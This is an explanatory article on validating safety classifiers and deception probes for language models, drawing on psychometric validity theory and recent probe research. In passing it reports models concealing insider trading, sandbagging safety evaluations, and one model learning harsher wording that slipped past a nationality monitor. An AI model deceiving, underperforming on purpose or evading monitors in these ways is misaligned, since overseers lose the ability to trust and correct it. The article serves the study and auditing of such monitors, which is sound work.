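# Auditing safety classifiers and probes: how to tell whether an instrument measures what it claims to measure

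## Probes, safety classifiers and how they are scored

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, automatically screen conversations for things they want to stop, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. There are too many conversations for staff to read, so developers rely on two kinds of software to score them. A safety classifier is a model that takes text as input (a prompt, a response or a whole transcript) and scores it for a property such as harmfulness. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes the text. Either becomes a monitor when a developer attaches it to a running system to raise alarms.

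Here, an instrument means a probe or classifier together with its scoring rule and any alarm threshold. Each instrument takes its name from the property it is supposed to measure, as in "deception probe" or "harmfulness classifier". The usual evidence that it measures that property is a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test examples. The strength of that evidence depends on how people build the instrument and what the score counts.

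### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. The list at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an openly downloadable Google model, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation.

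A single entry in such a list rarely means anything a person could name, but a combination of entries can. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that the structure is often approximately linear for certain concepts, which means that a weighted sum of the entries can mostly identify the concept.

A linear probe is that weighted sum. Its builder collects texts and labels each one positive (deceptive, say) or negative (honest), runs them all through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds one weight for each entry and a constant to add at the end. The score of a new activation *x* is

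score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until positives score near 1 and negatives near 0. A positive example with score *p* incurs a penalty of −log *p*, and a negative example incurs −log(1 − *p*), so confident mistakes cost the most.

In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 5,377 points by label, however the labels are assigned. A probe trained on a few hundred examples could therefore classify all of them correctly even if their labels were random. Builders guard against this by penalising large weights, which is called regularisation, and by judging the probe only on examples they kept out of training.

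The builder also has to pick a layer, usually by trying several. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Because a text has many tokens, the builder must also decide how to turn their activations into one score. Kumar reads only the last token of the response. Others average over all the tokens, which works badly when a dangerous passage is a small part of a long prompt, because the rest of the prompt dominates the average. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every token, keeping a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reporting the highest value it reached.

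### Text classifiers, and why cost favours probes

A safety classifier works from the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues built two to compare with their probes for detecting "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical advice. For the first, they took a language model, replaced the part that turns activations into next-token predictions with a classification layer, and retrained the whole model on labelled examples. For the second, which needed no training, they showed an existing model the text and two possible verdicts, high-stakes and low-stakes, and computed the score from the probability the model assigned to each.

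Such a classifier can monitor any model because it needs only text. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to, but it takes almost no extra compute because the monitored model has already computed those activations. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or about 54 billion for the Gemma model above. A linear probe needs about eleven thousand for the same token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors that performed about as well.

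The cost of a classifier matters to a company that screens every prompt. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. In their tests, linear probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the model it guarded, and added almost no cost. The study did not include direct attacks on the probes.

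Google has since deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed that deployment, and describes probes that look for cyberattack requests in users' prompts. It also recommends a cascade, in which the probe alone classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the doubtful ones. One such cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

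Anthropic's best-known safeguard of this type is the Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of text classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. Kramár and colleagues list Anthropic and Google among the companies that already use protections against misuse. Anthropic's researchers have also continued to work on probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, includes a 2026 design by Cunningham and others in its list of recent research and production systems. The design combines activations from several layers and scores text as it streams.

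### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

The operator needs a threshold to turn a monitor's score, which lies between 0 and 1, into an alarm. The monitor flags any example that scores above the threshold. Suppose a deception probe scores six responses. The three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags two of the three deceptive responses. Its true-positive rate, the share of positive examples flagged, is 2/3. It also flags one of the three honest responses, so its false-positive rate, the share of negative examples flagged, is 1/3. This pair of rates is the operating point. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

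| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots an instrument's true-positive rate on the vertical axis against its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis at each threshold. A good instrument's curve rises steeply at the left edge because the instrument can catch most positives while flagging few negatives.

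AUC is the area under that curve. It also equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, which is easier to calculate. Three positives and three negatives (the honest responses) make nine pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, for 3 points. The one at 0.7 scores above two and ties with the third, for 2.5. The one at 0.4 scores above two and below the honest response at 0.7, for 2. The total is 7.5 out of 9, or 0.83, which matches the area under the curve in the table.

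An AUC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, 0.5 is what random scores would produce, and 0 means that every negative outranks every positive. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it at 0.83. But the threshold of 0.5 would then catch nothing, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful at a given threshold.

Developers commonly choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on a calibration set, which is a set of examples they have used for neither training nor testing. If the set holds 1,000 harmless conversations and the target rate is 1%, they set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score.

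### A deception probe and its results

Later work on deception most often copies the probe design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Several teams have rebuilt the probe and described its construction in detail.

To build the probe's training data, the researchers took true sentences, such as one stating that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, and inserted each as the model's reply in two conversations. In one, the instruction before the reply was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." In the other, the same instruction asked for a dishonest person, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), or a deceptive one, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues,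 2026). There were 306 such pairs, according to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which uses the same method. The reply is identical in both conversations, so any difference between the activations must come from the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill's team fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the reply's tokens, leaving out the last five. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the same method in an exercise in catching models that hide their abilities. It explains that the last tokens are left out so that the probe detects mainly the intent to be dishonest rather than falsehood in the text. By the end of a sentence, the stated fact is complete, and whether it is true could affect the activations. The later teams score a new response by applying the probe to each token and averaging the results.

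*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) names two of the tests used on the probes, both run on Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model concealed insider trading. In the other, it sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Of the several kinds of probe tried, logistic regression was the best at telling deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Natarajan and colleagues report AUCs above 0.96 for the probe on such test sets, and Kumar gives the top figure as 0.999.

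An independent replication supports at least the lower figure. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* retrained the probe on layer 22 of the same Llama model and tested it on the original role-playing scenarios, obtaining an AUC of 0.963. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on 1,000 ordinary exchanges, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses. The paper judged that this matched the published result.

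This is impressive for a probe that learned from a few hundred encyclopaedia facts, but the result depends heavily on the pair of instructions used in training. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. They did not isolate the effect of swapping "dishonest" for "deceptive", but anyone who rewords the instructions is changing the part of the design that affected AUC most.

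That is less surprising given that the training labels record which instruction came before the sentence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A true statement about whales, which the researchers who built the training set wrote for the model after telling it to pretend, hardly fits that definition. The hope is that being told to act dishonestly and setting out to deceive leave a similar mark on the activations. The insider-trading result is evidence that they do, but other things could also leave that mark.

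Kumar trained probes on factual questions that the model was told to answer honestly in some cases and falsely in others. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer anyway, so no lie took place. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the probe's AUC was 0.998 on the cases with a lie and 0.999 on the cases without one. Kumar accepts that the probe may be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or may simply be recognising the prompt that asked for lies. A probe that only recognises the prompt could miss a model that deceives on its own initiative, because that model has received no such prompt.

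von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a different stand-in. When they wrote questions whose correct answer broke a formatting instruction and whose wrong answer obeyed it, most of the existing probes they tried ranked the wrong answers as the more truthful. Those probes were to a large extent tracking obedience.

An AUC on the original test data may not reveal either problem. AUC measures how well a score separates two sets of examples. Someone still has to show that the sets differ in the property the instrument is named after, and in nothing else that would separate them just as well.

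## What it means for a test to be valid

Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed. An anxiety test produces a number, but nobody can check that number against the anxiety itself. Psychologists developed a theory for judging such tests, which separates several questions that a single benchmark score combines.

### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same reading, and valid if the reading reflects the property the instrument is named for. Suppose a company sells a deception detector that counts the letters in a response. It is perfectly reliable, because the same response always gets the same number, but that number doesn't measure deception. A probe is automatically reliable in this sense, because its weights are fixed and the same activation always produces the same score. Rewording the response and scoring it again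 is a harder test of stability.

More serious instruments can fail in the same way. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about chatbots' habits, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and put each of its 300 items to 25 language models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. Items within each trait agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of such agreement, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.93. Contreras then recruited 151 people to rate the same models' replies to ordinary prompts. The correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings averaged 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

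Noisy human ratings could explain some of that gap. On average, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so unreliable ratings would lower the correlation even for a perfect test. Contreras puts this ceiling between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, which is far above 0.09. On guardedness, the trait people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14, so high reliability does not guarantee validity. Only verbosity did better, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

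### Criterion, content and construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the kinds of validity that most later writers start from. To assess criterion validity, the simplest kind, an investigator gives the test, obtains some outcome separately, and computes the correlation between the two. This is called predictive validity if the outcome comes later and concurrent validity if it comes at the same time. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks cares only whether the scores predict something useful.

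Content validity matters when the test items are a sample of what the tester cares about. The tester establishes it by defining the whole range of relevant items and sampling from it systematically. A benchmark for a classifier that detects cyberattack requests would have good content validity if it included requests for every kind of attack the operator wants to stop.

Construct validity applies to everything else, including properties such as anxiety or deception, for which the investigator accepts no single outcome and no list of items as fully adequate. If experts label transcripts and their labels are treated as the outcome, as in criterion validity, those labels need validating too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist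 has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is another measurement with its own errors, and so is a reviewer's verdict that a response is deceptive.

### The network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl replace a single criterion with a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things. They call this set of lawlike statements a nomological network. Researchers gain or lose confidence in the test as the network's predictions succeed or fail.

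Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead. So the researcher looks for results that would differ between the two interpretations. In the example, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. A measure of ambition should have correlated with social class and vocational aim, so the researcher rejects that interpretation and keeps the anxiety one.

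A network for a deception probe might include the predictions that scores will be higher when a model states something false that it gets right in other conversations than when it makes an honest mistake, that they will rise when misleading the user would serve a goal the model has been given, and that they will not depend on the length of the response. A probe that kept failing such predictions would no longer deserve to be called a deception probe. But the people judging the probe have to agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it has failed. Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception, so the same can happen with deception probes.

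One of their warnings applies directly to benchmarks built from contrasting groups. Churchgoers should score higher on a scale of attitudes to the church than people who stay at home, and a scale that showed no difference would be suspect. But a scale that separated the groups almost perfectly would also be suspect, because some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who stay at home are devout, so the scale would be measuring attendance rather than attitude. Kumar's probe may have the same flaw. It did just as well on the cases without a lie, so it may be detecting the instruction that separates the groups rather than the lie.

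Cronbach and Meehl also want researchers to state how valid a test is, rather than just that it "is valid". The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common, which can set rough limits on validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creative solutions, about 36% of the variance is plausibly relevant, so the share that reflects creativity is somewhere between 36% and 84%. The lower figure is tentative, because the test and the task might share something other than creativity. The same calculation works for a deception probe. If its scores correlated 0.6 with response length,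 and length had nothing to do with deception, at least 36% of their reliable variance would be irrelevant.

According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow the advice to quantify construct validity with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959) offer a more concrete procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence.

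Convergence alone is not enough, because a measure can also agree with things it ought to differ from. A new construct is meant to be distinct from those already in use, and discriminant evidence shows that the scores reflect that distinction. This evidence is needed because every score depends on both the property and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire score partly reflects a habit of ticking "agree", and a teacher's rating of one virtue affects ratings of the others. To separate the two influences, a researcher needs at least two constructs and two methods.

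Campbell and Fiske reviewed published data and found that most of it did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated one another on several traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty. Courtesy on the word test correlated only 0.13 with classmates' ratings of courtesy, slightly less than its 0.14 correlation with their ratings of *honesty*. The word test's reliability for courtesy was only 0.28, but the square-root rule would still have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.48. The ratings seem to have measured mostly how much classmates liked a child, or something equally general.

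### A worked table for deception and instruction violation

The same arrangement works for probes. Von Klinski's experiments suggest that existing lie detectors confuse two constructs, deception and instruction violation (a response that breaks an instruction in the prompt). An auditor could measure each construct with a probe and with a model judge, a language model that reads the response and rates it for a stated property. Each response would then have four scores, which form six pairs. The correlations below are invented and assume that all four instruments have a reliability of about 0.9.

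| Pair of instruments (invented data) | What the pair shares | Passing pattern | Failing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe and deception judge | Construct | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Violation probe and violation judge | Construct | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Deception probe and violation probe | Method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Deception judge and violation judge | Method | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Deception probe and violation judge | Neither | 0.18 | 0.27 |
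| Violation probe and deception judge | Neither | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Campbell and Fiske would first check that pairs sharing a construct have correlations well above zero, higher than those for pairs that share nothing, and higher than those for pairs that share only a method. The passing pattern meets all three conditions, since its correlations for those pairs, 0.70 and 0.68, are well above zero and higher than all the others in the column. A further condition, that the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them, is worth checking only when there are at least three constructs.

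In the failing pattern, the deception probe correlates at 0.30 with the deception judge and at 0.27 with the violation judge, so a developer who computed only those two numbers could report a positive result. But the two probes correlate with each other at 0.80, far more than either does with the judge of its own construct. If this were because deceptive responses in the data set usually break instructions as well, the two judges should agree about as strongly as the probes do, but they correlate at only 0.40. Most of the 0.80 therefore comes from something else the probes have in common, such as training prompts written to the same recipe.

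The table does not show that the judges are valid. They could be consistent and still wrong, and a probe cannot converge with a judge that measures something else. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small language models as judges of compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. They matched the annotated answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger judges may well do better, but their verdicts are also measurements and need to be validated.

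A probe and a judge are also not always different enough to count as separate methods. If a builder trained the probe on a judge's verdicts, agreement between the two is closer to reliability than to validity. Even if the probe was trained on other labels, language models may share habits that people do not. In Contreras's data, questionnaire scores for responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the ratings of a panel of model judges but 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras calls this comparison suggestive, since it comes from a single test with 25 models, but it is still a good reason to include human ratings, or some check on the facts, as a third method.

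### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its interpretation

Psychologists disagree about what this evidence supports. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts two positions. In Samuel Messick's theory, which became the dominant one, validity is a property of the interpretation of a test's scores. One test can therefore support both a valid and an invalid interpretation. Validity also comes in degrees, because the evidence for an interpretation can be stronger or weaker.

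*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues against confusing being valid with having evidence of validity. It says a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) gives a shorter definition, that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

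Both camps would reject the letter counter, but they can disagree about a deception probe that passes every check in the table and whose alarms human reviewers usually confirm. The disagreement arises if the model has no single internal state of deceiving, and several unrelated processes, such as playing a character, withholding a fact and obeying an order to lie, each raise the score. On Messick's account, interpreting a high score as a sign of deceptive conduct can still be valid, because the evidence for that interpretation is good. For Borsboom and colleagues, the probe is not a valid measure of deception, because the attribute it is supposed to measure does not exist. To defend the probe as valid, its builder would have to name a different attribute that exists and causes the scores.

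The verdicts are reversed for a new, untested probe that happens to respond to exactly the state it is meant to measure. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call it valid already, but on Messick's account nobody is yet justified in interpreting its scores.

Construct validity here means the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. This definition is close to Messick's, and it suits auditors because they have only evidence to work with, and evidence comes in degrees. Auditors also need the causal condition, that the construct must affect the score, because it identifies a failure that correlations can hide. If an order to lie raises the probe's score and also makes the model lie, scores and lies will be correlated even though the lying contributes nothing to the score. Borsboom and colleagues accordingly want validation research to study how the attribute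 affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to evaluating AI systems. They adopt Messick's view, which several professional bodies also endorse, and quote a line from Cronbach and Meehl that anticipates it: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

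In their method, an evaluator first asks whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. The evaluator then asks whether the claim concerns the same thing as the measurement and, if not, whether inferring one from the other relies on a construct. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. For example, a system that solves olympiad problems can probably do textbook linear algebra, but the same result is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

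The framework names five forms of validity. Content, criterion and construct validity are the familiar ones. External validity concerns whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity whether acting on the scores has the intended effects. Applied to a deception probe, the framework gives roughly the following ladder:

| Claim | What the claim concerns | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
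| The probe separates new examples made to the same recipe as its benchmark | The thing already measured | Proper coverage of that recipe |
| High scores predict which responses reviewers will call deceptive in live use | A different observable outcome | Also a correlation with reviewers' independent verdicts, in live conditions |
| The probe measures deception | A construct | Also convergent and discriminant evidence, and a score that responds to each part of the construct, such as outright lies and misleading omissions |

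A similar case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which helps support the modest claim that a high-scoring system can answer questions of that sort. Salaudeen and colleagues find the evidence in the original GPQA paper insufficient for the larger claim that the system has general reasoning ability, because the paper did not compare the scores with other tests of reasoning or establish how much of a high score reflects memorised knowledge. The main practical attraction of their framework is that rejecting the larger claim does not require rejecting the smaller one. For example, a probe that does not measure deception may still be a decent filter for one kind of transcript.

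The framework sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe the grades they give to claims as subjective. It also relies on nomological networks for claims about constructs, and they say AI still lacks such networks. The bottom row of the table is therefore the hardest to satisfy for now, and calling an instrument a "deception probe" assumes that it has been satisfied.

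### A theory built for people

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". The correlations they used to validate tests come from testing many people, who differ from one another in fairly stable ways, but a developer with a probe usually has only one model. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, accepts the classical theory of construct validity but lists what it leaves out: models' sensitivity to wording, the statistical dependence between their answers, changes over time, and the absence of stable traits. Lin cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when researchers placed an object on a box instead of in it, which makes it hard to say what trait such a test could be measuring.

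In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that even in tests of people, a measurement model of differences between people does not support causal conclusions about any one person. To draw such conclusions, the researcher has to model what goes on within the individual.

A monitor scores responses rather than personalities, so the correlations in the worked table are calculated across responses. They require a varied set of responses, some deceptive and some not, from the one model that the probe reads. Deception can vary from one response to the next without invalidating the analysis. Campbell and Fiske also ran this analysis on laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured by an activity wheel, while hunger measured by the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box. This matches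 the failing pattern for probes, in which different traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods.

This answer has limitations. A thousand responses generated from ten prompt templates carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones, and Lin recommends averaging within such groups or using statistics that account for the grouping. The correlations also depend on the mix of responses chosen. The objection still mostly holds when the aim is to rank models by honesty, because the models are then the respondents, and there are few of them, often from the same developers.

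The point about individuals also applies to language models. A correlation across thousands of responses does not show that deception caused the score on the one response that raised an alarm. But the cause is easier to test in a model than in a person, who cannot be returned to the same moment with one circumstance changed. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model again, alter one element, and see how the activations and the score change.

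## Defining the target and labelling examples of it

Rerunning a prompt with one element changed helps an auditor only if someone can tell which of the two responses is deceptive. Someone also has to judge whether each example in a probe's training set and benchmark is deceptive. These labels result from a series of decisions, and a probe can match them perfectly even if they no longer reflect what people were worried about.

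### From a worry to a label

Researchers build deception probes because they worry that a capable model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend and hide this from them. They first choose a construct that covers this worry, such as strategic deception. They then write a working definition that a person or a program can apply to a transcript, and use it to label each transcript deceptive or honest.

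*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a working definition of lying that is easy to apply. A reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. The transcripts come from LIARS' BENCH (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of honest and lying replies. The definition excludes most honest mistakes, because the model has shown that it can answer correctly. But it also excludes deception without instructions, which was the original worry, and misleading people with true statements.

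The construct may be narrower than the concern that motivated it. If the concern is harm, for example, a definition of deception is too narrow, because a model can do harm without deceiving anyone. Even with a sound definition, errors in the answer key produce bad labels.

### Falsehood, lying and deception

People use "deception" for at least three targets: a false statement, a statement the speaker believes to be false, and an attempt to mislead. Everyday cases separate them:

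| What the model does | False statement | Believes it false | Attempts to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a former office-holder as the current one, because its training data are old | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a villain's false alibi for a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists only the safety tests a product passed, when asked about its faults | No | No | Yes |
| Tells a manager it had no inside information, to hide a trade it made on a tip | Yes | Yes | Yes |

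In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. They acknowledge that ordinary usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues care most about that intention, but they consider known falsehoods an easier target. A detector for known falsehoods would respond to the villain's alibi, unless one holds that fiction isn't false, and would miss the selective list of tests. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and running the detector on its answers, which could catch the selective list if the model then had to lie to protect it.

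Intention is also a matter of degree, and Smith and colleagues borrow a scale for it from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Only the poker player resembles the AI system people fear. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

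It can be hard to tell whether a model's misleading behaviour is planned or habitual. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation. If a benchmark labels both kinds of behaviour "deceptive", an instrument may score well on it by detecting only the habits.

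### The problem of knowing what a model believes

Apart from plain falsehood, these targets all depend on what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann raised this difficulty in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They also tested probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. According to Natarajan and colleagues, those probes misclassified even negated versions of their training statements. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs should have changed its classification when the word "not" reversed a statement's meaning.

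Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. This test works well for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain. In plain conversation it also produces only text, so there are no actions to compare with its words. If it contradicts itself across conversations, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as its belief.

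Researchers usually treat a model's answer in a neutral conversation as its belief and assume that it still holds that belief when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who relied on the neutral answer would have labelled Gemini's claims to be Qwen as lies, though they may have been sincere.

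### Ways of establishing a belief

The most common way to distinguish lies from mistakes is to use only facts that the model states correctly when it has no reason to lie. For a test set called Varied Deception, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions, removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers, and kept only those the model under test answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. The set has about 5,000 examples and 64 system prompts of each type.

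One correct answer is weak evidence of belief, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Requiring correct answers to three rewordings of the question lowers that chance to 1 in 64, if the guesses are independent. Repetition makes lucky guesses less likely to pass, but it can't show that the model still holds the belief when a prompt encourages it to lie. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their prompts, such as those that ask for role-play, may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, so they use Varied Deception mainly to compare detectors with one another.

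The method also needs a reliable answer key. One part of LIARS' BENCH uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It counts a response as a lie if the model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question suggests a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues checked the original question set with a model built to answer without refusing. It marked 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer in the key, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Its assessments conflicted with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels on responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model makes mistakes, but manual spot checks suggested a similarly high error rate. When they audited a separately produced version of the data, the model flagged only one label as plainly wrong, and they concluded that the label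 was correct. The errors therefore seem to depend on how carefully people filter the questions.

Even a deliberate wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of the same test in which the user stated a dangerous purpose and demanded a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan. These wrong answers were deliberate, but given the explanation, they were hardly attempts to mislead anyone.

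Another approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Cooney and colleagues used this to build 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a specific flaw. Some of these models reason that the user is a woman and that they should deny knowing this, then say they don't know the user's gender. The researchers discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

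The models might still have learned to write such reasoning by rote, so the researchers also tested for the belief indirectly. For example, they asked the models to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had been taught in 78% of such tests, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. A comparable model from earlier research, which was supposed to believe that the user was female, seemed to hold its belief more weakly, as it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

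This is stronger evidence than a correct trivia answer, but it is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way can include only lies that someone has detected by other means. Smith and colleagues add that if the labels come from the chain of thought, a model that deceives without writing down its reasoning counts as honest.

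Asking the model is not a reliable way to get labels. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many model organisms, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about its training and goals. The ordinary version of the model, which has no hidden objective, claimed to have one.

### Which kinds of deception a probe covers

Correct labels are not enough if the examples cover only part of the construct. Suppose a benchmark contains 900 lies that the model told on instruction and 100 cases in which it concealed something on its own initiative. A probe that catches 95% of the instructed lies and 10% of the concealments has an overall true-positive rate of 86.5%, even though it misses most of the concealments.

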